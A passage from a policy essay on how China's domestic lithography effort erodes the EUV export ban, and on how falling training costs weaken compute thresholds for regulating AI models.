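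Progress has been faster recently. In 2025 SMIC was testing an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips from Yuliangsheng, a company with links to Huawei. In July 2026 a Reuters story that The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* reported that another company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion machines with teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Aishengna belongs to two state-owned shareholders and started in August 2023 with capital of 7 billion yuan. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027.

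Twenty machines would be less than a quarter of what AEI thinks China bought from ASML in 2024. Reuters' source said the machines needed more testing and were still far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase cautioned that a few machines prove little about volume production, which depends on speed, alignment and reliability over thousands of wafers. The factories would also still need foreign materials. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, notes that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist these machines use.

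China is further behind on EUV. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip.

No complete EUV machine has leaked, but parts and expertise have. The prototype's builders took components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries who hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates worked on disassembling and reassembling parts, with bonuses for those who succeeded. Sources in the project said that the machine would have been nearly impossible to build without former ASML employees. This fits the Defense Science Board's view in 1976 that know-how matters more than equipment. It also exposes a weak point in the ban, because the Dutch government can refuse a licence for a machine but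 has much less power over where a retired engineer works.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype EUV light source and said that 90% of the components were Chinese. It promised a commercial version in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the prototype performed far below what a factory needs.

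Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested to Jo that such announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. State-funded projects also have to show results to keep their funding. These motives make the announcements poor evidence of progress, though the progress could still be real. Orders from chipmakers that have a choice of suppliers would be more convincing.

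### Other ways to make the light

China could also try to avoid ASML's method of hitting tin droplets with a laser. One Chinese approach heats the tin with an electrical discharge after a laser does some of the initial work. This puts less strain on the electrodes, which overheat and corrode in older discharge sources. According to a Chinese commentary cited by TrendForce (2025), it is still doubtful whether the approach can match the performance and reliability of ASML's source.

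A more ambitious project at Tsinghua University in Beijing would use a particle accelerator to produce EUV light. In a technique called steady-state microbunching, electrons would circulate in very short, evenly spaced bunches and emit the light together. The project has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing.

Accelerators could supply much more powerful light than tin droplets, but China would still need the mirrors, masks and positioning systems to use it. The American company xLight is also developing an accelerator light source, and it plans to feed the light into ASML's machines rather than replace them.

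### A forecast from ASML's history

Forecasts of when China will have its own lithography machines must rely on very few precedents. AI Futures Project used ASML's development times as a baseline. It defined success as large-scale commercial use of the machines to make 7-nanometre chips (immersion DUV) or 5-nanometre chips (EUV). A prototype that produces light or a few chips doesn't count.

It made each forecast in two ways. The industry method measures how long the world's industry took from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, and adds that time to the date when China started. The product method finds the old ASML machine that most resembles China's current one, and adds the time ASML took from there.

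| Milestone | Method | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre DUV | Industry | 2002 + 30 years = 2032 | 2011 + 27 years = 2038 |
| 7-nanometre DUV | Product | 2025 + 8 years = 2033 | 2025 + 11 years = 2036 |
| 5-nanometre EUV | Industry | 2015 + 23 years = 2038 | 2021 + 23 years = 2044 |
| 5-nanometre EUV | Product | 2025 + 12 years = 2037 | 2025 + 14 years = 2039 |

For DUV, the industry method starts the count at SMEE's founding in 2002 or its first simple DUV machine in 2011. The product method equates Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype with an ASML machine from 2007. In 2015 ASML had a machine that could make 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC began making them commercially in 2018.

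China's EUV effort could have begun in 2015, when the "Made in China 2025" plan made EUV a goal, or around 2021, when Huawei became heavily involved. The product method compares the prototype Reuters reported with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008.

If the EUV dates are right, the 2019 ban will have a shelf life of 18 to 25 years. But the ranges show only how much the estimate changes with the dates chosen, and the true value could easily fall outside them.

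The method has faults that bias its forecast in opposite directions. For part of the 30 years that the industry took to reach 7-nanometre production, nobody needed such chips and the other equipment to make them did not exist. China knows its target and can skip dead ends, such as the xenon that ASML tried before it settled on tin. These differences make the forecast too late. But a forecast based only on ASML, the company that succeeded, also leaves out the chance of failure. Canon and Nikon had decades of experience and did not produce a commercial EUV machine.

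The industry method can be checked against the history of immersion machines. ASML shipped its first in 2004, 16 years after the first DUV research tool and 13 years after its own first DUV machine. Adding these gaps to the Chinese starting dates of 2002 and 2011 gives 2018 and 2024. Aishengna's first machines were due in 2026, so the method's dates would have been two to eight years too early. A single check proves little, and China is now spending much more, but the result is a reason to doubt that the dates in the table are far too late.

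### Shorter estimates

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect China to start producing immersion machines in high volume between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). That seems much earlier than the AI Futures forecast of 2032 to 2038. The UBS analysts think China is unlikely to succeed with EUV within the next decade.

The two DUV estimates mostly concern different milestones. UBS forecast when China would make immersion machines in volume, while AI Futures Project forecast when factories would use them to make 7-nanometre chips in volume. Based on Chinese patents on light sources and lasers, UBS also judged that China was about where ASML was in 2004. From that point, ASML took 11 years to produce a machine that could make 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC took 14 years to make the chips commercially. At the same pace from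 2026, China would reach the same two points in 2037 and 2040, later than most of the AI Futures dates.

Aishengna's production, reported a month after the AI Futures forecast, changes the forecast only slightly. AI Futures Project had expected a 2027 Chinese machine to resemble one that ASML introduced in 2009. If Aishengna's machine reached that level in 2026, the product method would give a forecast of 2032 to 2035, a year earlier than before. If the machine needs years more testing, as Reuters' source implied it might, the forecast may not change.

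Other forecasters expect faster progress. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines. China could have such EUV machines by then without affecting the ban much, because ASML itself spent 13 years at a stage that could be called pre-commercial.

### What AI could change

China can use modern AI to develop EUV, which ASML could not. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can help write. AI could also improve simulations, reducing the need for physical experiments, and help engineers use factory data to find the causes of defects. AI Futures Project considers how much AI will help one of the largest uncertainties in its forecast.

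The gain depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose China needs 12 more years from its 2025 prototype, as in the earliest EUV forecast, and 40% of that time is software, design and analysis that AI could do five times faster. The 12 years would shrink to about eight, moving the date from 2037 to 2033. If AI did that part instantly, the remaining 60% would still take just over seven years, until 2032. To bring the date into the 2020s, AI would also have to speed up the physical work of making mirrors, running wafers and waiting for parts to wear out.

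Automated laboratories and better robots might do some of that. But much of the delay comes from organisations learning to work together, and there is little evidence either way on whether AI can speed that up. ASML can use the same AI to improve its own machines, but a longer lead for ASML would not keep the ban effective for longer.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, American lawmakers introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close the DUV route. As Tom's Hardware described it that spring, the bill would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to all of China and restrict five named Chinese companies. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines made with American technology. Those rules would probably cover ASML's machines, since Cymer builds their light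 sources in California.

The bill also covers maintenance. Immersion machines need specialised servicing about every six months, and ASML often does it on site in China. When Khan and Flynn estimated in 2020 what a tool ban could achieve, they assumed that Chinese factories could not keep their machines running without outside help. If that is true, restricting service would reduce the output of machines China already has, which a ban on new sales cannot do. But it would also give Chinese engineers a strong reason to learn to maintain the machines themselves, and taking the machines apart is one way to learn how to build them.

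The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China could not make its own chips and probably would not be able to for years. He did not account for the hundreds of machines already in China. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, as Faisal reports, but Congress had not passed it. Negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban.

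A law would be harder to reverse than the executive rules that now govern chip exports, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out. The chip rules have changed five times, so this would help anyone who wants a lasting control. But it could become a problem if the law isn't updated as the technology advances, as happened with computer limits in the 1990s. The bill would also put pressure on the Netherlands, whose cooperation made the EUV ban possible. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), as much as $9 billion of ASML's sales is at risk.

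The strongest objection to the bill is that it might help China's toolmakers. They have struggled partly because Chinese factories preferred ASML's machines, and a total ban would leave those factories no alternative to Chinese tools. A similar shift has already happened with other equipment. The Chinese memory maker YMTC got about half of its factory equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted the company in 2022, and it is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines have sold much more since the controls began.

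But the Chinese government is already paying for domestic lithography, and Aishengna had started production before Congress acted, so the bill would add to an existing incentive. Whether it would gain time depends on how much further Chinese chipmakers could expand with imported machines before domestic ones are good enough. AEI's figures suggest they could expand a great deal.

### What the tool ban has achieved so far

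The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so power does not explain the difference. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

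Both weaknesses are expected in a chip industry without EUV. With multi-patterning, a factory gets fewer working chips from each wafer, and chips with larger features generally need more power per calculation. But the 7% figure compares only two sites, and China could spread its chips over more sites.

The tool ban is also only one of the causes. If Chinese companies could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, they could fill Horinger with them, and China's lack of EUV machines would hardly matter to its AI developers. The tool ban limits China's computing only while the chip control works reasonably well, so every H200 licence or smuggled server weakens the ban's effect. The chip control also depends on the tool ban, because it would soon lose its value if SMIC could make equally good chips.

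China would probably be behind even if it had received its EUV machine in 2019. TSMC had worked on the technology with ASML for years before using it commercially, and SMIC was much smaller and less experienced. SMIC might have needed until the mid-2020s to make good use of EUV, so some of today's gap would exist without the ban. The ban's effect should grow as TSMC moves further ahead. TSMC made its first commercial 7-nanometre chips in 2018, four years before SMIC sold any, and now makes 2-nanometre chips while SMIC is still trying to get a usable yield at 5 nanometres.

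## Large training runs and model architectures

China's shortage of good chips matters for AI because developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips at once. A run of that size is a possible bottleneck. Several governments now have rules for models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeds a set figure, but none has a comparable rule for architectures. A compute threshold works only while dangerous models need more operations than the threshold, and the number needed to reach any given level of performance falls every year.

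### Why the rules count operations

Most language models use variants of the transformer architecture, which Google researchers published in 2017. Anyone can download working code for a transformer. Developers have since become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy protects only recent refinements, and employees take what they know with them when they change jobs.

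It is also hard to judge how capable a model is from its architecture. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a far stronger Chinese model released almost six years later, and finds that their algorithms do not look very different. An official who saw only the designs would struggle to decide which model needed a licence.

A large training run is much easier to measure. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, 10^25 operations would take 1,000 chips a year, and 10^26 would take 10,000 chips a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for the smaller run and $70 million for the larger, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff and failed experiments.

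Developers can also estimate the total number of operations in a training run before it starts. A language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers called parameters. A common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check this figure against the customer's chip usage, without seeing the architecture or the data.

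So far, governments have not used this advantage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

### The thresholds in late 2026

The table lists the main thresholds. The treaty figures come from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys eight proposed international agreements. Only four of them give a number.

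| Rule or proposal | Operations | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must report serious safety incidents, and large companies must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties for large developers |
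| Treaty proposals, lower limits | 10^22 to 10^25 | Governments would license or monitor the training |
| Treaty proposals, upper limits | 10^24 to 10^27 | Governments would ban the training |

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. As of December 2026, Congress was considering several bills on frontier AI but had passed none.

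The rules in force determine which developers must report their activities to regulators, but they don't deny anyone a model. Nuclear safeguards are similar in that small holders of nuclear material have lighter duties than large ones. Only the treaty proposals would use compute to restrict which models can be built, and their upper limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would take, so the choice of limit depends heavily on how cautious its author is.

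### A filter, and Hooker's objection to it

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. Training compute predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts data it has not seen. Loss predicts what the model can do, which affects how much harm it could cause. Each link is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. For example, if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

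Some argue that a crude measure is good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look, if regulators then test those models before deciding what safety measures to require. European law already treats large websites this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its risks, although some platforms of that size are harmless.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that training compute was a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism overlooked what the thresholds were for. They agreed that the link between compute and risk would weaken, but expected it to weaken gradually.

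Heim and Koessler's reply works well for false alarms, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to do only some testing and paperwork. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because regulators may never examine them. Heim and Koessler suggest that rules for specialised models could catch some of these, but those rules would not catch a general-purpose model that had become cheaper to train.

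Hooker's prediction has held up better than theirs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Developers make such models by training a model to predict text (pretraining), then rewarding it for correct answers (reinforcement learning). Epoch AI cites an estimate that the early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

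*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later training typically added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. A regulator who followed that advice would have missed much of the difference between the two models. The EU and California count later training as well.

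Counting the compute used in every stage of training does not reliably rank models by capability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more of its effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. A ranking by training compute would therefore have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

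A fixed threshold also covers more developers over time. The compute used for the largest runs grew about fourfold a year, so these runs went from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in under two years. Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise a threshold, such as sparing small companies and excluding models that prove harmless, and reasons to lower it as training becomes more efficient. A training threshold may therefore need to move in either direction, whereas officials in the 1990s had to decide only how fast to raise their limits on computers.

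### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues explain what greater efficiency does with a short model. A developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance, f_a. Performance is therefore

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here p is something directly measurable, such as loss. Both functions improve over time, f_h through cheaper chips and f_a through better methods.

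The two consequences of falling cost described earlier follow from this. The access effect is the fall in the investment i needed to reach a fixed performance p, and the performance effect is the rise in p for a fixed i. The same improvement causes both, so a government can't help its own developers with better methods without making older capabilities cheaper for everyone who learns those methods.

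Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26/3^t after t years, which is 10^25 after 2.1 years and 10^24 after 4.2. A threshold of 10^25 operations would therefore stop covering the capability after about two years, even if chips never improved.

Cheaper chips let anyone limited by money reach a given capability sooner. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that operations per dollar double every 2.1 years. Combined with the tripling, this cuts the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of about 4.2 each year. The table follows three developers with fixed budgets, using Heim and Koessler's prices. Each entry shows how many operations today's methods would need to match what the budget buys.

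| Training budget | Today | After 3.2 years | After 6.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | 10^26 | 10^28 | 10^30 |
| $700,000 | 10^24 | 10^26 | 10^28 |
| $7,000 | 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^26 |

The largest developer has the 10^26 capability now, a small company gets it in 3.2 years, and an individual gets it in 6.4 years. But the largest developer stays a hundred times ahead of the small company, because the improvement multiplies everyone's budget by the same factor.

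In practice, the leaders' budgets also grow. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leading developers may also keep their best methods secret for a while. Larger budgets and secrecy both widen the lead, but only secrecy slows the access effect.

The lead matters less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvements add little. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, a latecomer could become as dangerous as the leader.

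Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use their stronger models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They doubt that this would work everywhere. Even a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

### How fast the required amount shrinks

The tripling in this example is close to a standard estimate for 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes that estimate to a study of 231 language models, which found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year.

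Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026, including later stages of training, was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the rate for models released between 2023 and 2025 at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale to compare models from different years, also found faster progress than earlier work but called its results broadly consistent with it. The table uses some of these rates instead of the tripling.

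| Fall in required compute per year | Basis | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | Standard estimate for 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 16-fold | Low end of MIRI's range | 10 months | 20 months |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months | 14 months |

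By Epoch AI's best guess, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of ten while a legislature spent a year debating a threshold. Even at the slowest estimated rate, a fixed threshold would be ten times too high in a little over three years.

Some researchers estimate these rates by choosing a level of capability and plotting the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Few models have both a known training compute and comparable test scores, so a single release can change the result enormously. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, an xAI model of similar performance, and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from these two models alone would give a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or about 244-million-fold a year.

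Others fit a statistical model to all the data at once, usually assuming that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who wrote the February estimate, reports a criticism that one of his papers may have overstated the growth rate by as much as nine times. Companies also tune their AI models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

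### Better data and larger runs

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. For models trained with 10^19 operations, better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

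Because the two gains were mostly independent, multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is far below Epoch AI's best guess. Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning, and developers may have better data than the public does, but part of the gap probably comes from the size of the models tested.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that many improvements work much better in large training runs. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes close to 90% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to improvements of this kind. It concludes that small models have progressed much more slowly than people assumed. But its experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations,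 and Epoch AI is wary of extending the results to runs 100,000 times larger.

If these results hold for large runs, a threshold that stopped people from training bigger models would erode more slowly than the usual estimates imply. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. In its example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The second would have needed 10^26 operations with the 2025 methods, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, the new methods may only match what the old ones would do with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and a developer below a cap would get this smaller gain of 2.5 times.

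Better data could instead favor small developers. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because they have less room for useless material. Small developers can also download public data that others have already cleaned. It is therefore unclear whether they benefit from progress more slowly than the leaders do, and the answer could change from year to year.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

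On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and its logarithm is the loss. Outsiders had never before seen such a series from a leading developer.

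Two days later the evaluation group METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The analysis found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that algorithmic efficiency is improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. To separate the two causes, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI used for each model. Converting a fall in loss into an equivalent amount of compute also requires estimating how much further the loss could fall, because part of the loss comes from randomness in the data that no model can predict.

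Under the widely used Chinchilla scaling law, the part of the loss that training can remove halves each time compute grows about a hundredfold. By a rough calculation, if that part was 1.0 at the start of the year, a fall of 0.156 would be equivalent to using about three times as much compute. If it was 0.5, the same fall would be equivalent to using about twelve times as much. Both figures would include the effect of any extra chips OpenAI used, and the Chinchilla law describes general text rather than OpenAI's code, so neither is an estimate of actual progress.

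In gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the acceleration, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a sudden drop in loss without any lasting change in the pace of research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly notes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but he still expects progress to keep accelerating.

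The record is good evidence that thresholds based on past rates could become outdated sooner than expected, but it doesn't provide a new rate for the table. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate is still the most useful central figure, although it predates most of the acceleration.

Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity as a shared safety measure. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects better methods and data as well as more chips. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that limiting pretraining loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Mowshowitz adds that companies split text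 into tokens differently and use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Cloud companies also could not check perplexity from outside, so regulators would lose one of the main advantages of counting operations.

### The price of using a model

The 13-fold annual fall in price used earlier to illustrate shelf life is for running a model, not training one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, it attributes only about threefold a year to better algorithms and 1.3-fold to cheaper hardware. The rest comes from sources such as changes in companies' pricing and models designed to be cheap to run.

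A developer can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to use. It might train a small model on far more data than would normally be worthwhile, or on the outputs of a larger model. The same paper cites an estimate that cutting the computation per answer tenfold takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

A training threshold applies to whoever makes a model, so price lists are poor evidence of how quickly the threshold becomes less effective. Prices matter more once a dangerous model is available, because they determine how many people can afford to run it and how often.

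### No known minimum

Fissile material is a better control point in this respect because physics sets a minimum amount. A chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape, as they do from a small enough piece of uranium. A skilled designer can compress the material and use less of it, which is one reason experts disagree about the IAEA's 25-kilogram figure. But no design can reduce the amount to almost nothing.

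No one has found a similar minimum for training compute. Physics sets a minimum energy for each operation, but no known physical law determines how many operations a model needs to learn chemistry or write software. There may be a minimum, and progress would slow as developers approached it, but nobody knows whether it is close to today's level or a million times lower.

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Suppose training such a model takes 10^26 operations today and a card performs 10^14 a second. The card would complete about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year, so the requirement would have to fall by a factor of about 30,000 before one card could train the model in that time. That would take a little over nine years if the requirement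 fell threefold a year, and four and a half if it fell tenfold.

These dates assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate at much smaller scales, but the experiments on small models give reason to doubt this. A single card may also lack the memory for such a run. But a few hundred untracked cards would need much less progress in efficiency, and governments would have trouble finding them too.

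### Ways around a threshold

A developer may also reach a capability without a large training run. The cheapest way is to use a model that somebody else has trained and released. Meta, for example, published the parameters of Llama 2 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues note that such a release is irreversible, since the original developer can no longer restrict what users do. Thieves could have the same effect by stealing an unreleased model. Barnett puts the parameters of leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

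The second way is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But someone had to train the original first, and a developer that only copies cannot overtake the model it copies. Distillation therefore spreads existing capabilities much more than it creates new ones.

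A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered frontier models, as well as models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Models distilled for less would have been exempt, and distillation gets cheaper for the same reasons that other training does.

More computation at the time of use can also make up for a smaller training run. A model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. By one estimate, cutting the compute needed per answer tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. This implies that a developer who trained with a tenth of the compute could compensate by using roughly three to ten times as much on each answer. That would be too expensive for a company with millions of customers, but perhaps not for a group that needs only a few good answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that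 existing compute thresholds do not cover this computation, although it still considers them useful for initial screening.

Barnett notes that very large amounts of computation would need a large cluster, which governments might already be monitoring. A developer could also spread one training run across many small clusters. The run's total computation would still exceed the threshold, but inspectors looking for a large data centre might not find it.

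### Whether small budgets catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that small budgets will eventually buy nearly as much performance as large ones. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000. Both start at $1,000 and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The gap in loss between their models grows at first and then shrinks. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises the paper in its brief *AI* (2026).

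The gap in loss between the two developers eventually shrinks because compute has diminishing returns. The next table shows this with simplified numbers. Better chips and methods multiply each developer's effective compute by four every year, and the leader's growing budget multiplies the leader's effective compute by a further 3.6. The part of the loss that training can remove starts at 1 and halves with every hundredfold increase in effective compute.

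| Year | Leader's spending | Leader's remaining loss | Meek developer's remaining loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 3 | $47,000 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 5 | $600,000 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 10 | $366 million | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

By the tenth year, the leader is spending 366,000 times as much as the meek developer, but the gap between them has fallen to about half its peak. The leader can reduce its loss almost no further, while the meek developer still gains from every improvement in chips and methods.

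If this is right, controls on compute lose value even against the newest models. The MIT researchers suggest that governments focus on large companies while they still have a substantial advantage, and use that time to develop safety procedures before similar models become widespread.

But a small gap in loss may not mean a small gap in what models can do. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but a large gap in capabilities. The MIT researchers acknowledge that their argument may not hold for models that learn from synthetic data or develop skills beyond imitating people. They also note that a small advantage can be decisive in direct competition, such as between attackers and defenders of computer networks.

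Pilz and colleagues respond to the broader worry about diffusion by arguing that the largest spenders still tend to reach new capabilities first. This is compatible with the meek models argument, since a leader can reach a capability first and keep only a small advantage afterwards. It also gives regulators a reason to watch the largest runs, where new dangers are most likely to appear, even if thresholds cannot stop a capability from spreading.

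How much warning a leading developer's training run gives depends on the rate of progress. If chips keep getting cheaper at the same pace, a developer with 1% of the leader's budget would match the leader's model 3.2 years later if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and about 21 months later if it improved tenfold each year. If the leader released its model's parameters, there might be no delay.

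## What to do when a bottleneck is expected to erode

A government that expects a bottleneck to erode should first decide whom it most wants to stop. The same input can keep a small group from a capability for decades but a large state for only a few years. A larger budget narrows the gap in the shelf-life formula, and a country with experienced engineers has less to learn.

### Three bottlenecks against three kinds of opponent

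The table gives rough estimates, assuming that governments enforce the control and nobody gives the capability away. The last row is about matching one particular AI model, not keeping up with the newest.

| Bottleneck | Small group | Middle-sized state | Great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Decades | 10 years or more | About 4 years |
| EUV machines | Decades | Decades | 18 to 25 years |
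| Training compute | 2 to 6 years | About 2 years | About 6 months |

Small groups can't build an enrichment plant. A middle-sized state can pay for one but may struggle to run it. Pakistan, using stolen plans, took about ten years to get one working, and Libya never did. The Soviet Union put whole industries to work on its bomb and needed four years after the war to build it.

No small group could assemble the thousands of suppliers behind an EUV machine, though it could buy or rent chips made by others. A middle-sized state might find the money, but it would also need chipmakers willing to spend years fixing the machine's faults. China has the money and the chipmakers. The figure for a great power is the AI Futures Project's forecast for China.

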